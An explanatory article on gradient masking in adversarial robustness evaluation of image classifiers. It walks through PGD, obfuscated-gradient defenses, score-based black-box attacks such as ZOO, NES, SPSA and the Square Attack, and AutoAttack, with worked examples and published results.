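# Gradient-free and transfer attacks as tests for gradient masking, from image classifiers to reasoning language models

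## Gradient masking and the logic of the test

Gradient masking occurs when a machine learning model's gradients don't point toward inputs that fool it, although such inputs exist nearby. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's error rises as each part of the input changes. The standard attacks on image classifiers use it to change the input in the direction that raises the error. A defense that spoils the gradient makes these attacks fail, so the classifier scores well in a robustness evaluation while staying about as easy to fool as before.

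Researchers look for masking by attacking a model without using its gradients. White-box attacks may use the model's weights and gradients. Black-box attacks use only its outputs, or are built without querying it at all. A gradient-free attack searches for a fooling input from the outputs alone, and a transfer attack takes inputs that fool one model and tries them on another. If either does better than a gradient attack, the gradient attack was weaker than it should have been. Most of this reasoning comes from work on image classifiers between 2016 and 2020, where the quantities involved have exact definitions.

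### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies one of them as a yield sign.

Given a classifier f and an image x with true label y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and x′ is within distance ε of x. Under the most common distance measure, the ℓ∞ norm, the perturbation limit ε caps the change to each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common value is 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. A change that small should not alter what the picture shows, so y is still the correct label. Much larger limits make the test meaningless. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues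 (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guess.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack. The score therefore depends on the attack, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such evaluations are very sensitive to the attack's settings.

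For image classifiers the standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with weights θ does worse on image x with label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

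∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so each pixel moves up or down by the same step α unless its gradient is exactly zero. 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attack repeats this update, often starting from a random point within the limit. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

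Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images, from 100,000 random starting points each, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would find inputs with much higher loss, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They allowed that isolated worse points might exist where these attacks couldn't reach them. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD's own adversarial examples, a defense called adversarial training, so their results don't necessarily apply to networks with masked gradients.

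### Masked gradients, by accident and on purpose

The term "gradient masking" comes from Papernot and colleagues, who used it for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest stored example. Its output jumps from one label to the next and is flat in between, so a gradient attack has no slope to follow. It often still misclassifies adversarial examples made for a smooth version of it.

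They showed the effect by training a surrogate model to imitate the target's answers and computing the attack on the surrogate. One defense they tried was adversarial training with small perturbations (ε = 0.15). An FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 fooled the defended network 10.12% of the time when computed on the network's own gradients, and 38.54% of the time when computed on the surrogate, even though the attacker had less information. When they trained the network against perturbations of 0.3, the surrogate's advantage nearly disappeared (0.91% with the network's own gradients, 1.31% with the surrogate). Under a stronger attack at 0.4, the network's own gradients worked better, at 29.56% against 10.30%. They took this to mean that the first network had become robust only in a tiny neighborhood of each image, where it had made its gradients small.

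Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, illustrates the difference between real robustness and gradient masking with a picture of a data point, a decision boundary and an arrow for the gradient. Real robustness moves the boundary away from the point, while masking turns the arrow without moving the boundary. Gomes also plotted the loss along the gradient direction. On masked networks, the loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a one-step attack that followed the initial slope produced an input that did not fool the network.

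Gradient masking can arise unintentionally, for example from differentially private training, which clips each training update and adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attacked digit classifiers trained this way. On one architecture with strong noise and a high clipping bound, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Earlier work had interpreted similar results as a gain in robustness, but Boenisch and colleagues traced them to masking. Other defenses mask gradients by design. The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input change which activations survive, which makes the prediction change abruptly. Its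 inventors intended this effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented it and twelve other defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) published the best-known count of masked defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that a defense's design necessarily causes, as opposed to masking that a network picks up in training, and they found three kinds.

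Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because a step in the defense has no usable slope. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 at ten levels becomes 1111110000. Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or its input at test time, so the slope an attacker computes for one random draw is unreliable for the next. Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense feeds its output back into itself many times before classifying. The attacker must then multiply slopes through a very long chain of computation, and the product becomes extremely large or shrinks toward zero.

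The study covered the papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. There were nine, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven completely. Against the seventh, Defense-GAN, their attack worked 45% of the time. For four of the defenses they give figures from before and after:

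| Defense | What it does to the image | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it, or rebuilds it from clean patches | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales it at random and adds a border | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
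| PixelDefend | Moves it toward more probable images | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The two defenses that held up were both networks trained on adversarial examples. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at half that limit.

To get these results, Athalye and colleagues had to fit each attack to its defense. Where a step had no slope, they ran the model forward unchanged but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Where the defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. These are adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and within the perturbation limit that the defense claims to withstand. A standard attack run at its default settings is not adaptive. Even an attack described as adaptive may be too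 weak, since nearly all thirteen of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented came from papers that had tried one. They think adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own tuning. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle of new defenses and adaptive attacks that break them.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

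- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no perturbation limit falls short of 100% success, although it could replace the whole image.
- Random sampling inside the limit, with 100,000 points or more, turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
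- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

The paper on thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. A version with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under the paper's white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%. The last sign can appear as an attack that raises accuracy. Gomes trained a network on one-step adversarial examples at ε = 16/255. The network classified 71% of clean images correctly, 77% of images under a one-step attack at 8/255, and 88.5% at 16/255. PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 0%.

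Athalye and colleagues say these signs may not characterize every case. Gomes finds them crude because they mostly indicate whether masking is present and reveal little about its extent. No single procedure can yet replace them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, lists gradient masking as unsettled, with no single method that handles deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

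### Why a better black-box result is evidence

The second sign is the one that this test turns into an argument, and the argument needs only two facts.

The first concerns what an attack measures. Let r be the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right at every point within ε. For a real network r is usually intractable to compute, because there are too many points to check. An attack A yields a stand-in, r_A, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after A has done its work. Whenever A fools the classifier, it has produced an adversarial example, so that input cannot count toward r. When A fails, the input may be robust, or A may have missed something. Therefore

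$$r \le r_A \quad \text{for every attack } A$$

Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose one. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) explain in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that lower bounds require mathematical proof, which is hard to obtain for large networks. Accuracy under their gradient-free attack was similar to or significantly lower than accuracy under PGD, and where it was lower, PGD's bound had been loose.

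In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of loss. The true adversarial risk is the average loss at the worst point within ε of each input. An actual attack reaches a lower loss, and they call the difference the model's *obscurity* to that attack. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy when they reran its original evaluation but less than 10% under a gradient-free attack, so at least 65 percentage points of its apparent robustness were obscurity.

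Several attacks together give a tighter bound than any one of them if the evaluator counts an input as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another succeeds on images 3 to 6. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but both fail on only four images, so r is at most 40%. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack on this principle in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack and the gradient-free Square Attack, and takes the worst result for each input.

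Someone who holds a model's weights can also feed it inputs and read its outputs, so they can run any black-box attack. The best white-box attack must therefore lower accuracy at least as far as the best black-box attack. If PGD leaves 75% accuracy and a black-box attack leaves 10%, a white-box attacker could have reached 10% by running the black-box attack. So PGD was not the best white-box attack available, and the 75% is a poor measure of the model's robustness.

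When a gradient-free attack beats PGD, masked gradients are a likely explanation, because an attack with more information should win. But PGD can also lose because it was run with too few steps, a poor step size or the wrong loss function. The size of the gap also matters. Gomes reports a PGD-trained network with 38% accuracy under PGD and 36% under a gradient-free attack, and does not count it as masked. Carlini and colleagues recommend inspecting the individual inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds, and say there should be very few.

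On a model without gradient masking, gradient-free attacks are weaker than gradient-based ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) breaks down its AutoAttack results by component, and the Square Attack leaves the highest accuracy of the four, as expected of the only component that doesn't use gradients.

### A classifier that rounds

A classifier with a single input can illustrate the whole argument. It takes a number between 0 and 1, rounds it down to one decimal place, and predicts class A if the result is 0.5 or more and class B otherwise. The input is 0.53, the correct class is A, and ε is 0.05, so the attacker may choose any number from 0.48 to 0.58.

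Every number from 0.48 up to just under 0.5 rounds down to 0.4 and gets class B, so adversarial examples exist and the true robust accuracy on this input is zero. If PGD starts from 0.53, it doesn't find them. Both 0.53 and nearby numbers such as 0.529 and 0.531 round down to 0.5, so any loss that depends on the rounded number is flat there and its gradient is exactly zero. Each update adds α times zero, so after a thousand steps the attack is still at 0.53, and the evaluator wrongly records the classifier as robust.

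Random guessing does better. The allowed interval is 0.10 long and the part that yields class B is 0.02 long, so one uniform draw succeeds with probability 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Ten independent draws all miss with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so at least one of ten succeeds about 89% of the time. (Starting PGD from a random point would also succeed 20% of the time, by the luck of the start; the steps themselves would still contribute nothing.)

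An adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding doesn't have to rely on luck. The attacker keeps the rounding when running the classifier but treats it as if it changed nothing when computing the slope. The loss then rises as the number falls, so with a step of 0.02 the attack moves from 0.53 to 0.51 to 0.49, which is class B.

### When the black-box attack fails

A black-box attack that succeeds where PGD failed shows that the gradient attack was weak, but a black-box attack that fails does not show that the model is robust, because its result is also only an upper bound on robustness. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, "but not the other way around".

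The rounding classifier shows this if its input is moved from 0.53 to 0.549. The attacker can then choose any value from 0.499 to 0.599, and only the lowest 1% of that interval gives class B. Ten random draws all miss it about 90% of the time. PGD fails and random search probably fails too, in which case the two results agree even though the classifier is still wrong at 0.499.

A more sophisticated gradient-free attack, which estimates the slope by comparing outputs on either side of the input, can also fail. At the original input of 0.53, a probe of 0.01 each way compares 0.52 with 0.54. Both round down to 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero. A probe of 0.04 compares 0.49 with 0.57 and detects the drop. Uesato and colleagues see this as the advantage of gradient-free methods, which measure the effect of finite changes, whereas the true gradient describes only an infinitely small region.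 This advantage depends on the attacker choosing a probe of the right size.

Gomes's measurements include networks that show no sign of gradient masking when PGD is compared with a gradient-free attack, but lose far more accuracy under AutoAttack. On a published defense called Adversarial Interpolation, PGD left 73.5% accuracy and a gradient-free attack left 73%, both at ε = 8/255. Those two figures alone give no reason for concern, yet AutoAttack cut the accuracy to 39%. For a network trained with clipped gradients, PGD left 11.5% and the gradient-free attack left 41%. PGD is expected to do more damage when gradients aren't masked, so this result also looked normal, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 0%.

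Authors still make the reverse inference. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for the Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, another black-box attack, and takes the similar results across attack types as a sign of genuine robustness. But it capped the Square Attack at 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump at 3,000, while Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks on images may well need more than 100,000. The attacks may therefore have run out of queries, although the figure for images does not carry over directly to malware features.

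Some defenses target the black-box attack itself. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that adds a fixed bias to the objective a query attacker tries to optimize. Averaging many answers removes random noise but not a fixed bias, so the attacker keeps optimizing in the wrong direction, much as a gradient attack does on a masked model.

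## Attacks that read the model's scores

A score-based attack needs one number from the target that changes as the attack gets closer to success. Image classifiers usually have one, because they give every class a score and pick the class with the highest. Most attacks use the margin, which compares the score of the correct class y with the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

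The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when another class scores higher than the correct one. The attacker tries to push the margin below zero while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. One family of attacks estimates the margin's gradient from queries and follows it as PGD would. The other makes random changes and keeps those that lower the margin.

### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

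The simplest estimate comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, short for zeroth-order optimization, meaning optimization from function values alone. The attacker raises pixel i by a small amount h, queries the model, lowers the pixel by h, queries again, and divides the difference by the distance between the two points:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, and eᵢ is a change of one unit to pixel i alone. With h = 0.01, if f is 2.003 at the higher point and 1.997 at the lower one, the estimated slope is 0.006/0.02 = 0.3.

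Estimating a gradient from the model's scores takes two queries for each number in the image. Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colors, or 268,203 numbers, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, that takes about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

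Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by not estimating the full gradient. Their attack picks 128 pixels at random, estimates the slope for each, changes those pixels and repeats. On large images, it first searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image. Later, it samples more often from the regions where earlier changes were largest. They report success rates comparable to those of one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time.

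They also had to take the logarithm of the model's probabilities. A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, so the raw probabilities barely change when the image changes. The logarithm spreads out the small values without changing their order.

### Estimating it along random directions

Later attacks change all the pixels at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate the gradient. NES queries the model on the image with random Gaussian noise added, then on the image with the same noise subtracted. It weights each noise pattern by the score it produced and averages many of these weighted patterns to estimate the gradient. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of that estimate.

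Uesato and colleagues chose a close relative, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Each direction v consists of +1s and −1s drawn at random, one per pixel and color, and the estimate from one direction is

$$g = \frac{f(x + \delta v) - f(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v^{-1}$$

where δ is the size of the probe and v⁻¹ contains the reciprocal of each entry, which for +1 and −1 is the entry itself. The attack averages g over n random directions, moves the image against the average, and projects it back within ε.

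A two-pixel image shows why averaging estimates from random directions recovers the gradient. Suppose the true slopes are 3 and 1. Along the direction (+1, +1), the function rises by 4 per unit, so the estimate is (4, 4). Along (+1, −1), it rises by 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). The average of the two is (3, 1). In each pixel's estimate, its own slope keeps its sign, while the other pixels' slopes get random signs and cancel in the average.

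The cancellation is imperfect with few directions. If all p pixel values have slopes of the same size, the typical error in one slope estimated from n directions is about √(p/n) times the slope. For the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 color image and n = 8,192, this factor is 0.6. For an Inception-v3 input it is 5.7, so most of the estimate is noise. The attack can still make progress because the errors' effects on the margin mostly cancel across pixels, while the effects of the correct part add up.

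Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images at ε = 0.05. The attack had the harder task of making the model choose one particular wrong class. It succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, by their estimate two to three orders of magnitude fewer than earlier gradient-estimation attacks needed. The number of queries still matters to an outside attacker, who may have to pay for them. One commercial image classifier they cite charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a free allowance, or about $2,400 for a million.

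Uesato and colleagues compared the three estimators on an undefended ImageNet network with 75% accuracy. With 256 estimates per step, SPSA left 29% accuracy, NES 30% and ZOO 72%. With 8,192 estimates, SPSA and NES both left 0%, and ZOO left 10%. Their version of ZOO, however, omitted the coarse search and the sampling of important regions. They concluded that the choice of estimator matters relatively little, since any attack gives a valid bound.

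### What a finite probe can cross

The rounding classifier in the previous section showed that a wide enough probe can detect a drop where the true gradient is zero. Random-direction estimators can do this too. NES estimates the slope of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the average of the original function over nearby points. This smoothed function can slope downhill where the original is flat.

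Suppose the rounding classifier's score is the rounded number and its input is again 0.53. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03, about one draw in six lands below 0.5 or above 0.6, which changes the score. The smoothed function has a slope of about 0.89, close to the slope of 1 the classifier would have without rounding.

Jagged functions work similarly. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises steadily with a fine ripple on top. Its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. The central difference quotient with a probe of 0.01 stays between 0.46 and 1.54, so it always has the right sign.

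Gradient-estimation attacks differ widely in how far they move the input to estimate the gradient. In ZOO, Chen and colleagues changed one pixel at a time by h = 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness level. ZOO therefore closely approximates the true gradient and is likely to fail where the gradient does. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) accordingly counts attacks based on finite differences among those that gradient masking can affect. SPSA, as Uesato and colleagues ran it, changed every pixel at once by δ = 0.01, which moves a 32 × 32 color image more than 5,000 times as far in straight-line distance as ZOO does.

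### Published defenses under SPSA

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to break defenses only where an ordinary gradient attack was impractical, and they broke two other defenses with gradients. The table gives each defense's accuracy under an attack like the one in its original evaluation, then under the stronger attack. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32 × 32 color images in ten classes.

| Defense | Images and limit | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
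|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradients over random draws |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through denoiser and classifier |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% (no improvement) | SPSA |

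JPEG compression rounds values, so it has no usable gradient, and its original evaluation relied on examples transferred from the undefended classifier. PixelDefend runs its own optimization on each image, which makes its gradients vanish. SPSA avoids both problems because it treats the defense and the classifier as a single function. SPSA's figure for PixelDefend is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached by adapting a gradient attack to the defense, even though SPSA used no knowledge of how the defense works.

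Each SPSA step used 8,192 directions with two queries each, so a run of the maximum 100 steps took about 1.6 million queries per image. Many runs ended within ten steps, but PixelDefend was so slow to compute that Uesato and colleagues tested it on only 100 images instead of 1,000. They caution that a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, as expected when gradients are reliable, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato and other colleagues used SPSA to check their own defense. The defended network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks reached similar losses on most images, which they took as further evidence against masking. This evidence is reasonable but limited, because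 both attacks follow a slope, and a loss surface that misleads PGD over short distances may also mislead SPSA over slightly longer ones.

### The Square Attack

The Square Attack doesn't estimate a slope. It's a form of random search, in which the attacker proposes a random change, keeps it if the result is better and discards it otherwise. (Automated jailbreaks of language models use the same idea on text.) Most of its efficiency comes from how it chooses the changes. For the ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

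1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each color channel by +ε or −ε at random, and query the model for the margin.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each color channel, pick a sign at random and set the perturbation of the whole square to +ε or −ε in that channel.
3. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the change. Otherwise restore the previous image.
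4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop when the margin falls below zero or the query budget runs out.

The side of the square depends on p, the fraction of the image to change. On an image w pixels wide, the side is the whole number nearest to √(p·w²), and never less than 1. For a 32 × 32 image and p = 0.05, the target area is 0.05 × 1,024 = 51.2 pixels. Its square root is 7.16, so the square is 7 pixels wide and covers 49 pixels. It can go in 26 × 26 = 676 places, with eight combinations of signs for the three colors.

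Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, and the correct class scores 0.62 and the runner-up 0.30, a margin of 0.32. A pixel inside the square had a red value of 120 in the original image and is at 128 after earlier changes. The attack draws a minus sign for red, so it subtracts 2ε, or 16 levels, which brings the value to 112, the lower limit. (A plus sign would have taken it to 144, which the projection would bring back to 128.) All 49 red values in the square move to their lower limits in the same way, and the other two colors get their own signs. If the scores are now 0.58 and 0.35, the margin has fallen to 0.23 and the attack keeps the square. If the next square raises the margin to 0.27, the attack discards it.

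With a budget of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. In this example the square's side shrinks from 7 pixels to 5, 4, 3 and 2, and from step 2,000 the attack changes one pixel at a time. The attack makes fast progress with large squares at first, then uses small ones for later adjustments.

The rounding classifier shows the advantage of searching at the limits of the allowed interval. With the input at 0.549, only 1% of the interval was adversarial, so uniform guesses nearly always missed. But that 1% lies at the very edge, so a search that tries only 0.549 − 0.05 and 0.549 + 0.05 finds it half the time on the first try. The same search would miss adversarial inputs that lie only in the middle of the interval.

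The squares suit image networks because the first layer usually applies small filters, perhaps 3 × 3 pixels, at every position. A 7 × 7 square contains 25 complete 3 × 3 patches, a 3 × 16 rectangle contains 14, and a single row of 49 pixels contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that squares, or shapes as close to squares as possible, contain the most patches for a given area. In their experiments on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, attacks using scattered pixels with independent signs needed 401 queries on average, compared with 153 for squares with independent signs and 73 for squares with one sign per color. Replacing the stripes with random noise raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

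### Query counts and defended models

*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tested the Square Attack and three gradient estimators on undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Of the estimators, Bandits reuses information from earlier steps, and ZO-signSGD keeps only the sign of its estimates. Each table cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries.

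| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2%, 1,763 | 8.7%, 1,335 | 6.5%, 918 |
| Bandits | 8.4%, 1,339 | 3.4%, 854 | 4.6%, 596 |
| ZO-signSGD | 10.6%, 927 | 7.8%, 887 | 2.2%, 687 |
| Square Attack | 0.5%, 217 | 0.0%, 78 | 0.0%, 31 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues report nearly the same Square Attack averages of 197, 73 and 31 queries. Their median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the starting stripes alone fooled that network on at least half the images. Any wrong class counted as a success in these attacks, which is why the NES counts are much lower than the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues report. Wang tried to improve the method, but placing 16 squares at a time roughly doubled the queries, and other schedules for shrinking the squares made little difference.

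Low query counts on undefended networks are weak evidence about masking, so the comparisons on defended ones matter more here. The clearest case is the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. The ℓ2 version of their Square Attack shrinks the perturbation in one window of the image so that it can enlarge it in another. At a limit of 2.5, the network's accuracy was 69.2% under PGD from one starting point, 36.0% under PGD from the best of 100, 32.4% under the Bandits attack, and 2.4% under one run of the Square Attack.

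The Square Attack was also tested against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two training methods that keep a network's raw scores close together or small. On a digit network trained with logit squeezing, PGD left 70.6% accuracy from one start and 5.0% from 10,000 starts, while a single run of the Square Attack left 2.6%. On the three other networks of this kind, the Square Attack beat one run of PGD but not PGD with many restarts. In those cases gradients could still find the adversarial examples, but only with more restarts than most evaluators would run.

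The attack's advantage was much smaller on digit networks under the ℓ∞ limit used in their training. With 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, it reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained network, TRADES, to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box result then known. It reduced the accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. Differences this small show that PGD had missed a few adversarial examples, but they don't show that the defenses were illusory.

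### Why AutoAttack includes it

AutoAttack runs its four attacks with fixed settings. The two PGD attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε and measures progress at preset checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

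The two versions use different losses, because the standard one can mask gradients by itself. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 produces this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio, where z stands for the raw scores, or logits:

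$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin with its sign reversed, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It uses gradients but approaches the decision boundary differently from PGD. The fourth, the Square Attack, is run once with 5,000 queries. It needs no gradients, so it covers the cases where the other three might fail together.

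*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tests AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used a PGD attack with 180 restarts. The table gives accuracy in percent under each component attack for a few models that show how the components complement each other.

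| Model | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019), CIFAR-10 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
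| TRADES, MNIST | 95.60 | 93.60 | 93.58 | 94.62 | 92.97 | 92.83 |

On the first network, all the gradient attacks agree and the Square Attack is weaker, as expected when gradients work. The networks of Atzmon and Pang have very large score differences, which made the cross-entropy loss almost useless. Switching to the DLR loss fixed this, even though the attack still used gradients. On k-Winners-Take-All, whose activations switch abruptly when the input changes, FAB found no adversarial examples, and even the better version of Auto-PGD left accuracy 12 points higher than the Square Attack did. The Square Attack was also the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine digit models.

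Square Attack alone would be a poor substitute for the full AutoAttack set. It lowered accuracy below the originally reported figure on only 17 of the 49 models, and on one model it left accuracy about 70 percentage points higher than the best attack did. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. According to a project description indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version might not be enough.

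Randomized defenses need modified attacks, since the same image can get different scores on two queries. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. They dropped FAB because it returns images right at the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the classifier can undo the attack. They changed the Square Attack to accept a square only if it lowered the average margin over 20 queries, and limited the attack to 1,000 steps to save time.

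This version measured lower accuracy than reported in all nine evaluations of randomized models, but the gradient attacks accounted for nearly all of the drop. On one model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 11.69%, while the Square Attack reduced it only to 79.32%. The released code's preset for randomized defenses runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks, so it includes no gradient-free attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) warns that black-box attacks can be weak against randomized ensembles, so adding one may not help much.

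### Saturated, rounded and noisy scores

Score-based attacks replace the gradient with differences between scores, so they fail when those differences disappear or are misleading. The differences can disappear when a saturated classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class. An evaluator with access to the model can use the raw scores instead. An outsider can take logarithms of the probabilities, as Chen and colleagues did, if the service returns enough digits.

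Rounding removes the small digits that these attacks rely on. With two classes and probabilities rounded to two decimals, the service reports 1.00 for the correct class whenever its raw score leads by more than about 5.3. An attack that cuts the lead from 12 to 6 therefore still gets 1.00 from every query. NES and SPSA then estimate a slope of zero. The Square Attack accepts only strict improvements, so it keeps its starting stripes and tries each new square without building on earlier ones.

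Some services return only the top class and its score. Ilyas and colleagues handled this by starting from an image of the class they wanted and gradually moving it toward the original image while keeping that class on top. The attack worked on 93.6% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624. With no scores, it rose to 2.7 million.

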